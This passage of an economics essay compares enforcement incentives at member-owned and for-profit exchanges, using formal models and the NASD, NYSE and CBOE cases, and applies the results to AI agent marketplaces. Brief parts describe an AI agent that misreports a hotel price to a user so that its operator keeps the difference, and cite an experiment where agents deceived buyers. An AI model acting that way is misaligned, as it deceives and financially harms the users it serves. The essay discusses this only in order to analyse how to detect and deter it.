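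But this reply depends on the platform collecting nearly everything a safe seller earns. Suppose it charges $2 instead of $20. A safe seller still costs it $6 in expected damages, so it loses $4 on each interaction and would block even a seller it knew to be safe. Liability of $10 per harmful event would work much better at that fee. The platform would expect to pay $1 for a safe seller, which is less than its fee, and $5 for a harmful one, which is more. The objection is therefore serious for platforms that take a small cut, including API providers whose customers earn far more from an agent than they spend on tokens.

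The platform could also raise its fee to cover the damages, but then honest sellers pay part of the cost. *Platform Liability and Innovation*, by Madio, Lefouili and Jeon, studies marketplaces that sell copies of branded products. It shows that if a marketplace responds to liability by raising commissions, this can lead the brands that liability is supposed to protect to innovate less.

To limit their risk when accepting a new merchant, acquirers often hold back part of its takings for some months as a reserve against chargebacks. The reserve prevents a dishonest merchant from disappearing with that money, which honest merchants eventually get back. This ties up cash that a small business may need, but it lets the business start trading.

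In Hua and Spier's model, a non-refundable entry fee is less effective because it can deter harmful sellers only if the platform also catches some of them. If it replaced the $20 interaction fee in the example, safe sellers would pay at most $20 to enter. A harmful seller who expects to make $40 would also pay $20, unless the platform had more than a 50% chance of blocking them before they traded.

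### Making sellers stake money on their claims

A deposit can also cover a particular promise. A seller who advertises a battery that lasts ten hours deposits money and loses it if the claim turns out to be false. If lying would bring in an extra $10 and one lie in four is discovered, any deposit above $40 makes lying unprofitable on average. Because the seller pays in advance, they still lose the deposit even if they have nothing else left by the time a victim complains.

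*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of staked claims in an experimental marketplace where AI agents could deceive buyers about product quality. The experiment had 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. Agents used deception, and staking limited it. The published summary doesn't give the size of this effect, so staking may have removed most of the deception or only a little.

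The number of rounds also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because participants averaged about 20 rounds each and one person's choices in successive rounds are likely to be similar. An experimental market also avoids the hardest part of running such a scheme, deciding whether a claim was false. The researchers can set the quality of each product themselves, whereas a real marketplace would have to pay someone to judge claims such as "suitable for beginners". If the marketplace judges them itself, its fee on every sale gives it a reason to be lenient with sellers who make many sales.

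## A model of enforcement at member-owned and for-profit exchanges

Regulators worried about the same leniency when financial exchanges began to operate for profit. The Stockholm Stock Exchange made the change in the early 1990s, and by October 2006 at least 19 exchanges or their parent companies had listed their own shares. The SEC's *Concept Release* of 2004 warned of "potential new conflicts of interest" at self-regulatory organizations owned by shareholders.

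*Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges* (Reiffen and Robe, 2008) opens with the SEC's fear that for-profit self-regulatory exchanges "may commit insufficient funds to regulatory operations". It quotes similar warnings from the International Monetary Fund and from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, where Reiffen and Robe both worked. The working paper, which a journal published in 2011, concludes instead that, under certain assumptions, an exchange run for its shareholders checks brokers more often than one run for its members.

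Exchanges had been making a looser version of this argument. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, consulted self-regulatory organizations for *Regulatory Issues Arising from Exchange Evolution* (2006). All 15 that replied said that a for-profit exchange has a great deal to lose if investors stop trusting it. They had an interest in saying so, since regulators were debating how much power exchanges should keep. But several added that the conflict of interest was worse at mutual exchanges, which are owned by the members they are supposed to police. Steil (2002) had already given an independent reason to take that seriously, arguing in *Changes in the Ownership and Governance of Securities Exchanges* that owners' commercial interests are just as powerful at a mutual exchange.

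### Why members prefer weak enforcement

Reiffen and Robe build on the model of a member-run self-regulatory organization (SRO) in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005). In the model, brokers trade for customers who can't see how well a trade went, so a broker can report a worse result than the real one and keep the difference. The SRO decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish based only on its members' welfare. DeMarzo and colleagues show that it investigates less often than customers would like.

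Even honest brokers benefit from weak enforcement, because it protects their income from competition. A customer who can't count on the exchange to catch a lie has to give the broker a reason to be honest, by letting the broker keep part of every good result. A rival broker can't win the customer by offering to keep less, because a broker who keeps less has more reason to lie. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), an earlier version of the paper, shows that if brokers don't mind risk, controlling enforcement is worth as much to them as being a monopoly.

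### How a government threat makes an SRO stricter

DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government that cares about customers and can investigate brokers itself. The government sees how often the SRO checks before deciding whether to add its own checks. Customers pay for the government's checks, which cost more than the SRO's because the government knows the business less well.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) turns the model into a game with specific numbers. In the main version, a government check costs four times as much as one by the SRO. Without government oversight, the SRO would check 32% of bad results, giving its members a payoff of 17 and customers 7. Both payoffs change when the government oversees the SRO.

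| SRO checks | Government's best reply | Members' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Check 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | Check another 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | No checks | 11 | 13 |

The government makes up any shortfall in the SRO's enforcement, so members can no longer get the weak enforcement they want and can only choose who does the checking. Expensive government checks drive some customers away, so the SRO does better to do all the checks itself, and the government never has to investigate anyone.

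Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people play versions of this game for ten rounds, some as SROs and others as governments. By the last rounds, 50–60% of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with the 11% expected from random choices in the simpler versions. Almost all the governments responded sensibly by then. The SROs had more trouble because they had to anticipate the government's reaction. The experiment supports the model's logic but suggests that a threat is less effective when the SRO doesn't foresee it.

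The government also has to know how often the SRO checks. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) studies an SRO that can announce one policy and carry out another. In the game above, if the government believed a promise to check 67% and stayed away, the SRO would gain by checking only 32%, since its members would get 17 instead of 11. A sensible government therefore doesn't believe the promise and checks 67% itself. The SRO then has no reason to check anything, and the payoffs fall to 8 for members and 6 for customers. Van Koten proposes light supervision, in which an official verifies that the SRO does what it announced but doesn't need to investigate brokers.

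### One trade at each kind of exchange

Reiffen and Robe leave the government out of their main comparison and vary who owns the exchange. Suppose a customer asks a broker to sell a share. The share sells for either w1 = $90 or w2 = $110, with probabilities π1 and π2 of one half each. Only the broker sees the price, so a broker who sells at $110 can report $90 and keep the other $20.

The exchange checks a fraction p of low reports. Each check costs c = $2 and always reveals the true price. High reports need no checks, because a broker gains nothing by overstating the price. The exchange can fine a lying broker everything the broker has, which is the $20 kept from the customer (w2 − w1) plus the broker's own wealth (ω = $20). The largest fine is therefore $40, and it goes to the customer. The customer trades only if the sale brings in μ = $94 on average after the exchange's fee, perhaps because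 another exchange offers that much.

Brokers compete for the customer's business, so the customer sets the terms. After a low report, the customer takes the whole $90. After a high report, the customer has to leave the broker at least as much as lying would bring. A liar gains $20 if nobody checks and loses $20 of their own money if somebody does, for an average of 20(1 − p) − 20p = 20 − 40p. The most the customer can take from a $110 sale is therefore 110 − (20 − 40p), or 90 + 40p. In symbols:

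customer's share of a good sale = w1 + p(w2 − w1 + ω)

The broker keeps less from a good sale as checks increase, from the full $20 at p = 0 to nothing at p = 0.5.

A mutual exchange wants its brokers to keep as much as possible, so it checks as little as it can without losing the customer. Its fee only covers the cost of checking. Half of all reports are low, so the fee is half of 2p, or p dollars. The customer gets an average of 90 + 20p from the sale and pays p, which leaves 90 + 19p. This equals $94 when p = 4/19, or about 0.21. The general formula is:

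p (mutual) = (μ − w1) / [π2(w2 − w1 + ω) − π1c]

A for-profit exchange charges whatever the customer will bear, which is everything above $94, or 20p − 4 dollars. Each extra percentage point of checking raises this fee by $0.20 and costs $0.01. The exchange therefore keeps adding checks until brokers earn nothing, because any further squeeze would make them leave. That happens at p = 0.50, where the fee is $6:

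p (for-profit) = (w2 − w1) / (w2 − w1 + ω)

fee (for-profit) = w1 + π2(w2 − w1) − μ

An average sale brings in $100, and the two exchanges divide it differently.

| Average per sale | Mutual exchange | For-profit exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Low reports checked | 21% | 50% |
| Customer, after the fee | $94.00 | $94.00 |
| Broker | $5.79 | $0 |
| Shareholders | – | $5.50 |
| Cost of checks | $0.21 | $0.50 |

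### Why shareholders pay for more checks

Brokers report honestly at both exchanges. The for-profit exchange makes extra checks to reduce the reward that customers have to pay brokers for honesty. At the mutual exchange, the brokers who receive that reward are also the owners, so they have no reason to reduce it. Shareholders of a for-profit exchange don't receive it. They can capture that money only by checking brokers more often, which lets customers keep more of each good sale, and then raising the fee. If the for-profit exchange checked only 21% of low reports, it could charge $0.21, which would cover the cost of the checks but leave no profit.

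More generally, comparing the two formulas shows that the for-profit exchange checks more whenever it makes money, meaning whenever its fee exceeds its checking costs.

Customers end up with $94 under either policy, because the for-profit exchange takes the benefit of stricter enforcement in fees. Stricter enforcement is therefore a poor measure of how well customers do in this model. The for-profit exchange also spends an extra $0.29 per sale on checks that prevent no additional lies. Reiffen and Robe acknowledge that owners as a group would lose from converting if enforcement were the only change, so exchanges must have converted for other reasons, such as new technology and competition.

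Competition for customers narrows the gap in enforcement because the mutual exchange has to check more reports, while the for-profit exchange only has to lower its fee. If another exchange offers customers $98 instead of $94, the mutual exchange has to check 42% of low reports to keep them. The for-profit exchange still checks 50% but has to cut its fee to $2. If the offer rises to $99.50, both check 50% and the for-profit exchange earns nothing.

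Technology that makes checks cheaper doesn't necessarily lead to more monitoring when the people being monitored decide how many checks to run. The mutual exchange inspects 21% of low reports when a check costs $2, but would inspect 27% if it cost $10. Customers pay for the checks, so a lower price leaves them better off, and brokers can then weaken enforcement without losing them.

### Poor brokers and brokers who can leave

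The wealthier brokers are, the larger the fines they can pay and the fewer low reports an exchange has to check. If brokers had no money of their own, the largest fine would be the $20 they had kept, and the for-profit exchange would have to check every low report, while the mutual exchange would check 44%. If each broker had $60, the for-profit exchange would check 25% and the mutual exchange 10%.

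Reiffen and Robe also consider brokers of unequal wealth whom customers can't tell apart. Suppose 40% of the brokers have $20 and 60% have $10. A poorer broker can pay at most $30, so raising the fine to $40 adds deterrence only for the richer ones. The exchange has two sensible policies. It can set the fine at $30 and check often enough to keep every broker honest, or set it at $40, check less often and tolerate lies from the poorer brokers.

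If the poorer majority controls a mutual exchange, it chooses the second policy, under which the exchange checks 26% of low reports instead of 29% and the poorer brokers lie about every good sale. Their average income rises from $5.71 to $6.10 per sale, while that of the richer brokers falls to $4.81. A for-profit exchange with the same brokers would check 67% of low reports, and nobody would lie. But even in this model, the most favorable to for-profit exchanges, it would tolerate lying if fewer than one broker in 18 were poor, because deterring those few, who have nothing to lose, would mean checking everyone more often.

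An exchange can also suspend a broker, and Reiffen and Robe suggest treating the broker's future earnings as part of ω. A for-profit exchange leaves brokers little to earn, so suspension is a weaker threat there, and the exchange would have to check brokers even more often.

In one variation, brokers can lose money on a bad sale, which can make checks unnecessary. A broker with at least $10 could guarantee the customer $100 whatever the share sells for. The broker would lose $10 on a bad sale and gain $10 on a good one, but would have no reason to lie, because the report wouldn't affect the payment. Reiffen and Robe doubt that brokers' contracts usually work this way. The guarantee resembles the deposits that sellers can stake on their claims, except that nobody has to decide whether a claim was true.

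These results assume that brokers could earn nothing elsewhere, because Reiffen and Robe set that amount to zero in the model. If a broker could earn $3 per sale at another exchange, the for-profit exchange could check at most 35% of low reports without losing that broker. At $5.79, it could check no more than the mutual exchange does. The brokers with the best offers elsewhere are likely to be those who bring the most business, so the exchange has the most reason to be lenient with them.

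### Where the result breaks down

The for-profit exchange checks more because checks let it charge more. If checks no longer let it charge more, it loses its reason to check, and this can happen in several ways in the model.

Checking no longer raises profit if the victims are outsiders. Customers won't pay a higher fee to prevent harm to somebody else, so an extra percentage point of checking still costs $0.01 but no longer brings in $0.20. The most profitable number of checks is then zero, even at a mutual exchange. Reiffen and Robe therefore limit their claim to "trade practice" rules, which prohibit brokers from cheating their own customers, for example by front-running (trading ahead of a customer's order and worsening the price). The claim doesn't cover price manipulation, where some of the benefit of enforcement may go to rival exchanges. Most enforcement cases at US futures exchanges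 in the decade before the paper concerned trade practices, so the model still applies to much of the enforcement those exchanges did.

In Hua and Spier's basic model, by contrast, a platform with no liability polices too little, and the analysis is the same if the victims are the public at large. The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about who pays. In Reiffen and Robe's model, customers pay the exchange a higher fee for policing. In Hua and Spier's model, users pay nothing, and the platform collects its fees from the sellers they need protection from.

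A for-profit exchange can still profit from checking even if checking raises its fee only slightly. Each percentage point of checking costs $0.01, so it is worthwhile as long as it raises the fee by more than that, which is a twentieth of the increase in the example. When checks are cheap and accurate, customers have to notice only some of the benefit.

Suppose customers can't see how often the exchange checks. An exchange that promises to check 50% of sales and quietly stops checking saves $0.50 per sale. Brokers who find out will report every sale as $90, leaving the customer with $84 after the $6 fee. If customers trust the exchange's promise, it earns more by not checking. If they don't, they expect $90 at most and take their business elsewhere, so the exchange gains nothing by checking.

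Reiffen and Robe think the temptation to lie is stronger at a mutual exchange. Once customers had agreed to the terms, its brokers would gain $4.21 per sale from lying, while a for-profit exchange would save only $0.50. This seems right, but customers would lose more at the for-profit exchange. They would be $10 worse off than they expected, compared with $4.21 at the mutual exchange, because they had relied on checks instead of paying brokers to be honest.

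A reputation built over years may discourage this, and a listed company's annual report shows roughly what it spends on enforcement. But spending is a crude guide because, as IOSCO notes, an exchange can cut its regulatory budget either by neglecting enforcement or by buying better monitoring technology. Reiffen and Robe suggest that governments review what SROs budget for enforcement and what they actually spend. This is close to van Koten's remedy, though verifying the number and quality of checks would be more useful than verifying the spending.

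The exchange also needs to be free to set its fee. If competition or a regulator held the fee at $0.30, the for-profit exchange could no longer charge for extra honesty. It would check 21.5% of low reports, which is just enough to keep its customers and almost the same share as the mutual exchange checks. If its customers also had nowhere else to go, it wouldn't check at all.

Finally, every sale in the model is made for a customer who would trade through any honest broker, so policing doesn't reduce the exchange's volume. In a real market, some of the worst offenders trade for themselves. A trader who secretly buys from and sells to the same account to fake activity pays a fee on every trade. An exchange that earns $5.50 per trade after costs would lose $5,500 by removing an offender who made 1,000 such trades, and it would gain nothing in return unless the fraud was driving other traders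 away.

These conditions vary from market to market, so the model can't show whether exchanges became stricter after they converted. Reiffen and Robe ask whether enforcement budgets, staff and the frequency of investigations increased, but they leave that question to others.

### What the model implies for AI agents

Among AI platforms, the model best fits a marketplace whose agents work for its own users. Suppose an agent finds a hotel room for $90, tells the user that the best price was $110, and passes the difference to the operator who built it. The user sees only the report, as the customer does in the model, but the marketplace may have a log of every offer the agent received. If users know that the marketplace audits these logs, they will pay more to book through it, and it can take the increase in fees. A for-profit marketplace then has good reason to catch dishonest operators, and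 more reason than one the operators own together.

Software could make such audits much cheaper than $2. But the model assumes that every check finds the truth, and real audits miss some lies. If audits caught only one lie in four, checking every low report would have the same effect as perfect checks on 25% of them. The marketplace could then charge $1 per booking, which at $2 per audit would only just cover its costs. If audits caught 80% of lies, the marketplace could match the result of perfect checks by inspecting 63% of low reports. Audit accuracy can therefore matter as much to a profit-seeking marketplace as the price of an audit. The model also leaves out false accusations, which would drive away honest operators.

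Anonymous operators are like brokers with no wealth, because they lose little from a ban or a fine. Under the formula for the for-profit exchange, the marketplace would then check every low report. Verified identities, deposits and delayed payments raise ω, so the marketplace can deter the same operators with fewer checks. An operator with enough money could also quote the user a fixed price for the room and keep whatever it saved, so it would have no reason to lie about what it found.

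An API provider fits the model less well. It charges the same token price whether or not the developer's agents are honest, so it resembles the exchange with a fixed fee. Policing might still attract customers if they value a cleaner service. But strangers who receive an agent's fraudulent messages pay no fee that the provider could raise as fraud declines. The outside buyers in ClawHub's cryptocurrency scheme paid no such fee either.

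Enforcement effort is hard to see even where users are the victims, because neither Anthropic's ban counts nor Bouzoukas's proposed figures would show how hard a company looks for offenders. An independent examiner could come closer to measuring the p in the formulas by listing agents on the marketplace that break the rules in known ways, then publishing how many the marketplace found. The examiner would need to keep the test agents secret and away from real users. A marketplace that did well could advertise its result.

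Publishing results also has a drawback. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty find that a self-regulatory organization's investigations can displace the reputational penalties customers impose, and leave customers worse off. Users of an agent marketplace might likewise stop comparing operators' records once they saw a badge of approval. If the marketplace checked only enough to keep users from leaving, they could lose more by being less careful than they gained from the checks.

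Reiffen and Robe's model has no equivalent of Meta's penalty bids, because the exchange charges every customer the same fee and passes fines on to the victim. Hua and Spier also rule out charging detected offenders more, and note that a platform able to do so would need to face more liability to restore its incentive to police. An AI company that charged developers it found suspicious more for access would be in this position, even if it described the higher price as a deterrent.

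The comparison between owners also changes when a platform supplies the agent itself. A company that runs both the marketplace and its shopping agent collects the commission when the agent steers a user to an expensive hotel. Because the company is both exchange and broker, it is more like the mutual exchange, although shareholders own it. It would gain nothing by reducing the agent's profits, which are already its own. Under the model, it would enforce just enough honesty to keep users from leaving. It could check outside operators on the same marketplace much more strictly, since it doesn't receive their gains.

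## Enforcement failures at the NASD, the New York Stock Exchange and the CBOE

Member-owned markets were failing to police their members long before any large US exchange sold shares to the public. The best-documented cases involve the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). A later case, against the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE), began while members owned the exchange and ended after it had passed to shareholders.

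### Nasdaq's missing eighths

The NASD was a membership body for brokers and dealers that ran and policed the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq relied on market makers, dealers who each quoted a price to buy a stock and a higher price to sell it. The spread is the gap between the dealers' highest buying price and lowest selling price, and a customer who buys a share and immediately sells it loses that amount.

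In the early 1990s, most Nasdaq prices could move in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In a 1996 report, the SEC found that market makers followed an unwritten convention of quoting a stock only in steps of a quarter when their own spreads in it were 75 cents or more. This made the smallest possible spread 25 cents, so a customer who bought and resold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 instead of $125. Before May 1994, 78% of domestic stocks priced above $10 on Nasdaq's main list traded this way.

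Dealers could have quoted finer prices on Nasdaq, because they did so for the same stocks on Instinet, a private, anonymous trading system. There they used all the eighths about equally often, and about 85% of their quotes beat the best price on Nasdaq. Those quotes didn't affect what they had to offer the public. Dealers who narrowed a spread on Nasdaq could expect angry phone calls, and some other dealers would refuse to trade with them.

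The NASD knew about this by 1990. That June, a member of its trading committee described the convention as an "ethic", and the committee left the matter to a dealers' trade association. In 1992, a senior executive described the peer pressure in a memo to top management, but the NASD still investigated nobody. In May 1994, the press reported on a study by the economists Christie and Schultz that suggested tacit collusion. The NASD publicly denied the problem and commissioned research to discredit the study.

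The NASD did enforce some rules energetically. Market makers disliked an automated system that executed small orders against their quotes, and the firms that used it most. The NASD set up a phone line for reporting abuses of the system and ran special inspections of those firms. In 1994, the same firms filed several thousand complaints that market makers had refused to trade at their quoted prices. An NASD committee excluded most of them using criteria that contradicted the rule against such refusals. The NASD brought only two formal cases of this kind that year against firms that also belonged to the NYSE, which included the larger brokerages. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned.

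Market makers had a majority on the NASD committees central to discipline. Staff needed a committee's permission to open a case, and the committee then helped decide it. NASD managers asked member firms to rate individual examiners. The NASD was lenient mainly towards its most powerful members and strict with firms that cut into those members' profits, whereas the model of member-run enforcement predicts leniency towards members in general.

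The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD put regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board, and agreed to end the committees' power to block cases. It also pledged an extra $100 million for surveillance and staff.

The SEC's report gives no total for investors' losses. The Justice Department alleged in a Federal Register notice that the convention amounted to illegal price-fixing, although its investigators had found no express agreement among all the dealers. Investors sued separately, and 37 brokerages settled for $1.03 billion, according to a 1998 Wall Street Journal article that Inductive quotes. The settlement was about ten times what the NASD promised to spend on better enforcement, though its size reflects legal risk as well as harm.

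### Trading ahead of customers at the NYSE

The NYSE assigned each stock to a specialist, a trader on the exchange floor who matched customers' orders. Specialists could trade for their own firm when no customer wanted the other side of an order, but not when two customers could trade with each other.

If one customer will sell at $20.00 and another will buy at $20.05, a specialist who buys from the first and sells to the second keeps five cents a share that should have gone to the customers. Traders called this interpositioning. In trading ahead, the specialist fills one order from the firm's account and leaves the other customer with a worse price. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), specialists at all seven firms on the floor engaged in these practices between 1999 and 2003, costing customers more than $158 million.

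The exchange had software to catch trading ahead, but its settings made it miss most cases. The software ignored any order that had been on the specialist's screen for less than 90 seconds, later 60. It also produced no alert unless the gap between the specialist's quoted prices was at least 6.25 cents, which was the smallest price step when the exchange chose the threshold. When the step fell to one cent, the exchange kept the old threshold for almost a year and a half, then lowered it only to five cents.

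Small gains add up on a busy exchange. Investors traded 352.4 billion shares on the NYSE in 2003, so one cent a share on 1% of them would have come to about $35 million. An AI platform that investigates only large losses would likewise miss an agent that takes a little from each of many users.

Until June 2002, analysts usually reviewed one randomly chosen day a month for each specialist firm, and at most three alerts from that day unless they found a problem. If a specialist had cheated on five of a month's 21 trading days, the review would have had a 76% chance of missing all five. In 1996, the exchange's internal auditors recommended reviewing whole weeks. The surveillance department agreed but took six years to make the change.

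Most of the alerts that staff did see never reached an investigator.

| NYSE action on trading ahead and interpositioning, 1999–2002 | Number |
|---|---|
| Automated alerts | Nearly 4,000 |
| Alerts that analysts referred for investigation | About 200 |
| Letters of admonition | 6 |
| Fines | 24, totalling about $17,500 |
| Cases that investigators sent to the enforcement division | 0 |

Surveillance staff thought that about 75% of the alerts they reviewed were likely violations, so false alarms don't explain these figures. If that rate held for all the alerts, there were some 3,000 likely violations, or 15 for every referral. Analysts generally referred an alert only if it was part of a pattern, and patterns were hard to see when they looked at only one day a month.

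Investigators then confirmed the trades they had received and seldom looked for others. They did not interview the specialist before accepting a firm's explanation that most of 28 instances were "inadvertent clerical error". Yet trading ahead took several more keystrokes than matching two customers, which took only two. They dropped another case because the customer had lost only $37 and they assumed nobody would knowingly cheat for so little.

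Enforcement also depended on which rule analysts cited. One NYSE rule against trading ahead generally required proof of intent, and a likely breach led to formal discipline. Another required no such proof, and the surveillance department could handle breaches informally. Analysts almost always cited the second rule. One firm received a fine for 28 instances in 1996, a caution for 24 more in 1998 and a $1,000 fine for another 30 in 1999. Across all firms, the exchange's fines came to about $1 for every $9,000 of harm, although the harm figure covers an extra year.

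Many of these specialists may not have committed fraud in the legal sense. In 2009 the SEC cleared a group of them of fraud but found that their trading had broken the exchange's rules.

The NYSE, a not-for-profit corporation with revenue of almost $1.1 billion in 2003, had enough money to do better. In 1999, after a scandal involving floor brokers, the SEC had also ordered it to monitor everyone on the floor continuously, including specialists. The exchange made some improvements but still missed most violations, so the order was not enough without a check that the exchange was obeying it.

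The 2005 settlement added such checks. The exchange set aside $20 million for an outside auditor to examine its enforcement every two years until 2011, and in return the SEC didn't seek a civil penalty. The SEC (2005) also required the exchange to test audio and video recording on the trading floor, and its chief regulatory officer to certify compliance every year. The specialist firms gave up the $158 million and paid $90 million in penalties.

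The National Stock Exchange, a smaller exchange, ran no surveillance until 2004 for breaches of its rule against trading ahead of customers. The SEC found that it had missed hundreds of thousands of such trades.

### Who policed the NYSE after 2006

The NYSE became a listed company in March 2006, when it merged with Archipelago, an electronic exchange. After the merger, its regulatory staff worked for NYSE Regulation, a not-for-profit subsidiary. Most of the subsidiary's directors had to come from outside the parent company's board, and the parent could not spend regulatory fines on its business or pay them to shareholders. But the subsidiary still depended on the parent for much of its budget.

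In July 2007, the NASD absorbed the part of NYSE Regulation that oversaw brokerage firms and took the name FINRA. It had sold Nasdaq by then, so it no longer owned a stock market whose trading volume it might want to protect, though it still depended on industry fees. NYSE Regulation continued to watch trading on the exchange.

The NYSE handed most of that job to FINRA in June 2010. FINRA was already doing similar work for Nasdaq and several other exchanges, and presented the deal as a way to combine surveillance across markets. Combined surveillance helps because someone who manipulates a price on one exchange can take the profit on another, where the first exchange's staff may not see it. Institutional Investor called the handover "a further retreat from its self-regulation business" by the NYSE.

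The arrangement lasted about five and a half years, until the end of 2015. Compliance Week reported that the NYSE would take back most surveillance, investigation and enforcement when the contract ended. NYSE Regulation then did this work for the group's three stock exchanges and two options exchanges.

| Period | Who watched trading on the NYSE | Who paid | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
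| Before March 2006 | A division of the exchange | The exchange | Members owned the exchange |
| 2006 to June 2010 | NYSE Regulation | Its listed parent, and regulatory fees | The parent influenced its budget |
| June 2010 to 2015 | Mostly FINRA | The NYSE, under a contract | The NYSE could take its business elsewhere |
| From 2016 | Mostly NYSE Regulation | Its listed parent, and regulatory fees | The parent influenced its budget |

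FINRA's analysts had less reason than the exchange's own staff to worry about losing a busy trader. But FINRA had reason to keep the NYSE as a client, and a client may prefer a cheap or gentle regulator. The exchange's decision to leave shows that it chose who policed it, subject to the SEC. It may have wanted lower costs or more control over the technology rather than gentler enforcement. The exchange remained legally responsible for enforcement throughout, and NYSE Regulation supervised FINRA's work.

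### The CBOE and optionsXpress

Short sellers sell shares they don't own, usually after borrowing them, and hope to buy them back more cheaply. An SEC rule at the time gave a broker three days to deliver the shares. A broker that missed the deadline had to buy or borrow them by the start of trading on the fourth day. The rule was meant to stop traders from selling shares that nobody ever supplied.

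Customers of optionsXpress, an online broker and CBOE member, found a way to keep such a position open. Each time the broker told them to buy the missing shares, they did so, but at the same time sold options that let someone else buy the same number of shares far below the market price. The options' buyers usually used them at once and took the shares, so the broker still hadn't delivered. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of optionsXpress, Inc. and Jonathan I. Feldman* (2016), one failure to deliver shares in the retailer Sears lasted at least 120 trading days. On one day, a single customer's repurchase made up 32% of all US trading in Sears shares.

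Other brokers had turned this customer away because they would have had to pay the high cost of borrowing the shares. By relying on the customers' trades, optionsXpress avoided that cost. It allowed the strategy to continue, telling the customer that it wanted to "keep his business", and earned about $1.57 million in commissions.

The CBOE received a complaint in February 2009 and opened an investigation that month. Its lead investigator and his supervisor had no formal training in the rule. They thought customers could break it, although it applied only to brokers, and they didn't know what a failure to deliver was. The investigator concluded that "[n]o fails ever occurred". In September the CBOE closed the case with a warning letter about a different matter. In 2010, another investigator spent about half an hour comparing dates in the broker's records, and in December sent letters saying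 that no violations were apparent.

The broker then used the CBOE's decision in its defence, telling FINRA the exchange had looked at the same trades and found nothing to act on. FINRA had begun its own investigation in the first half of 2009 and kept it open. Its investigator thought the failures were among the longest she had seen. But FINRA didn't stop the trading either and eventually deferred to the SEC. The broker stopped the trading in March 2010, a month after receiving SEC subpoenas.

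SEC staff had also spoken to the CBOE twice in 2009. The staff said that the rule could be broken only if a failure had occurred, and the CBOE wrongly told them that none had. One SEC participant found the calls "incredibly confusing" and asked for details in writing. The CBOE sent a memo, but the two sides never discussed it. A government backstop can therefore fail when it relies on a self-regulatory body for its facts.

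Poor training could explain all of this, but not what the CBOE did after the SEC began investigating the broker in December 2009. The SEC (2013) announced that the CBOE had failed to give SEC staff information they requested and had helped the broker prepare its written argument against being charged. CBOE staff edited the draft, and some of their edits were inaccurate and misleading. The exchange had also made "customer accommodation" payments to some members and not others, with no rules governing such payments.

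In the order, quoted in NYU's *Defendant Name*, the SEC described "a systemic breakdown" in several of the CBOE's "regulatory and compliance responsibilities". The CBOE paid $6 million without admitting or denying the findings. It reorganized its regulatory division, raised the division's budget, trained its staff and hired a chief compliance officer. In 2016, the SEC upheld the charges against optionsXpress over its failures to deliver and imposed a $2 million penalty on top of the commissions. It dismissed the fraud charges against the customer.

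### Was the CBOE's conversion to blame?

The dates don't support a simple story in which shareholders arrived and enforcement collapsed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2006 | The CBOE, still member-owned, begins to operate for profit |
| 2008 | It moves surveillance of short selling to another department |
| February–September 2009 | It investigates optionsXpress and closes the case |
| December 2009 | The SEC begins its own investigation |
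| 15 June 2010 | The CBOE's shares start trading |
| December 2010 | The CBOE sends optionsXpress letters clearing later trades |
| April 2012 | The SEC charges optionsXpress |
| June 2013 | The CBOE agrees to pay $6 million |

The CBOE botched and closed its main investigation almost nine months before it demutualized. Long before that, in 1989, the SEC had censured it for a similar failure to enforce some of its rules despite "compelling circumstantial evidence" and told it to deal with potential conflicts of interest.

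But members were thinking like shareholders before the IPO in June 2010. Mondo Visione reports that the CBOE "streamlined" its 2006 operating budget as it began to operate for profit, and that its pre-tax income for the first half of that year rose to $32.0 million from about $8.7 million. FOW's *CBOE's IPO is a hit* reports that each of the 930 memberships became 80,000 shares. *CBOE shares surge 15% in IPO* (Barr, 2010) gives the offer price as $29, which made each membership worth $2.32 million. Members who expected their memberships to become shares had reason to want higher profits years in advance. We don't know whether the budget changes affected the surveillance of short selling, and the SEC blamed the 2008 transfer between departments.

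The exchange probably helped with the broker's defence after the conversion, since the help came between December 2009 and April 2012 and firms usually submit such arguments near the end of an investigation. It could have wanted to help under either form of ownership, because the broker was a part-owner of the mutual exchange and a customer that brought trades to the listed one. The case therefore shows a conflict of interest both before and after the conversion, but doesn't establish which was worse.

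### Later fines on for-profit exchanges

The $6 million the CBOE paid was the first financial penalty against an exchange for failures of regulatory oversight. The CBOE would have taken in that much in eight or nine days at its 2006 rate of revenue. The SEC had already fined for-profit exchanges over the services they sold. In 2012, the NYSE paid $5 million for sending market data to some paying customers before it reached the public feeds, a case covered in FindKnowDo's *NYSE Agrees to Settle Charges Relating to Differentials in Speed of Information*. In May 2013, Nasdaq paid $10 million over its handling of Facebook's first day of trading.

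Larger penalties followed. Two exchanges formerly owned by Direct Edge paid $14 million in 2015 because their rules didn't accurately describe some order types and they had given full information about those order types only to certain members. The NYSE paid $14 million in 2018 for several violations, including its conduct during a trading halt.

Most of these cases concerned how exchanges ran their own businesses, not whether they were lenient with dishonest members. They are still relevant to the profit motive, since an exchange that sells faster data has reason to favour the firms that buy it. They provide little evidence about whether for-profit exchanges pursue misconduct less vigorously, especially as FINRA was doing much of that policing for them.

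The size of a fine isn't a good measure of the failure. The SEC didn't fine the NYSE in 2005, though the exchange had missed $158 million of harm. In FindKnowDo's *CBOE Charged for Regulatory Failures (with Barrentine Comment)*, Barrentine suggests that the SEC probably fined the CBOE because it had become a listed, for-profit company and a fine would get its attention. If so, fines could rise after exchanges become for-profit companies, even if their enforcement stays the same.

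### Why investors can't sue over bad policing

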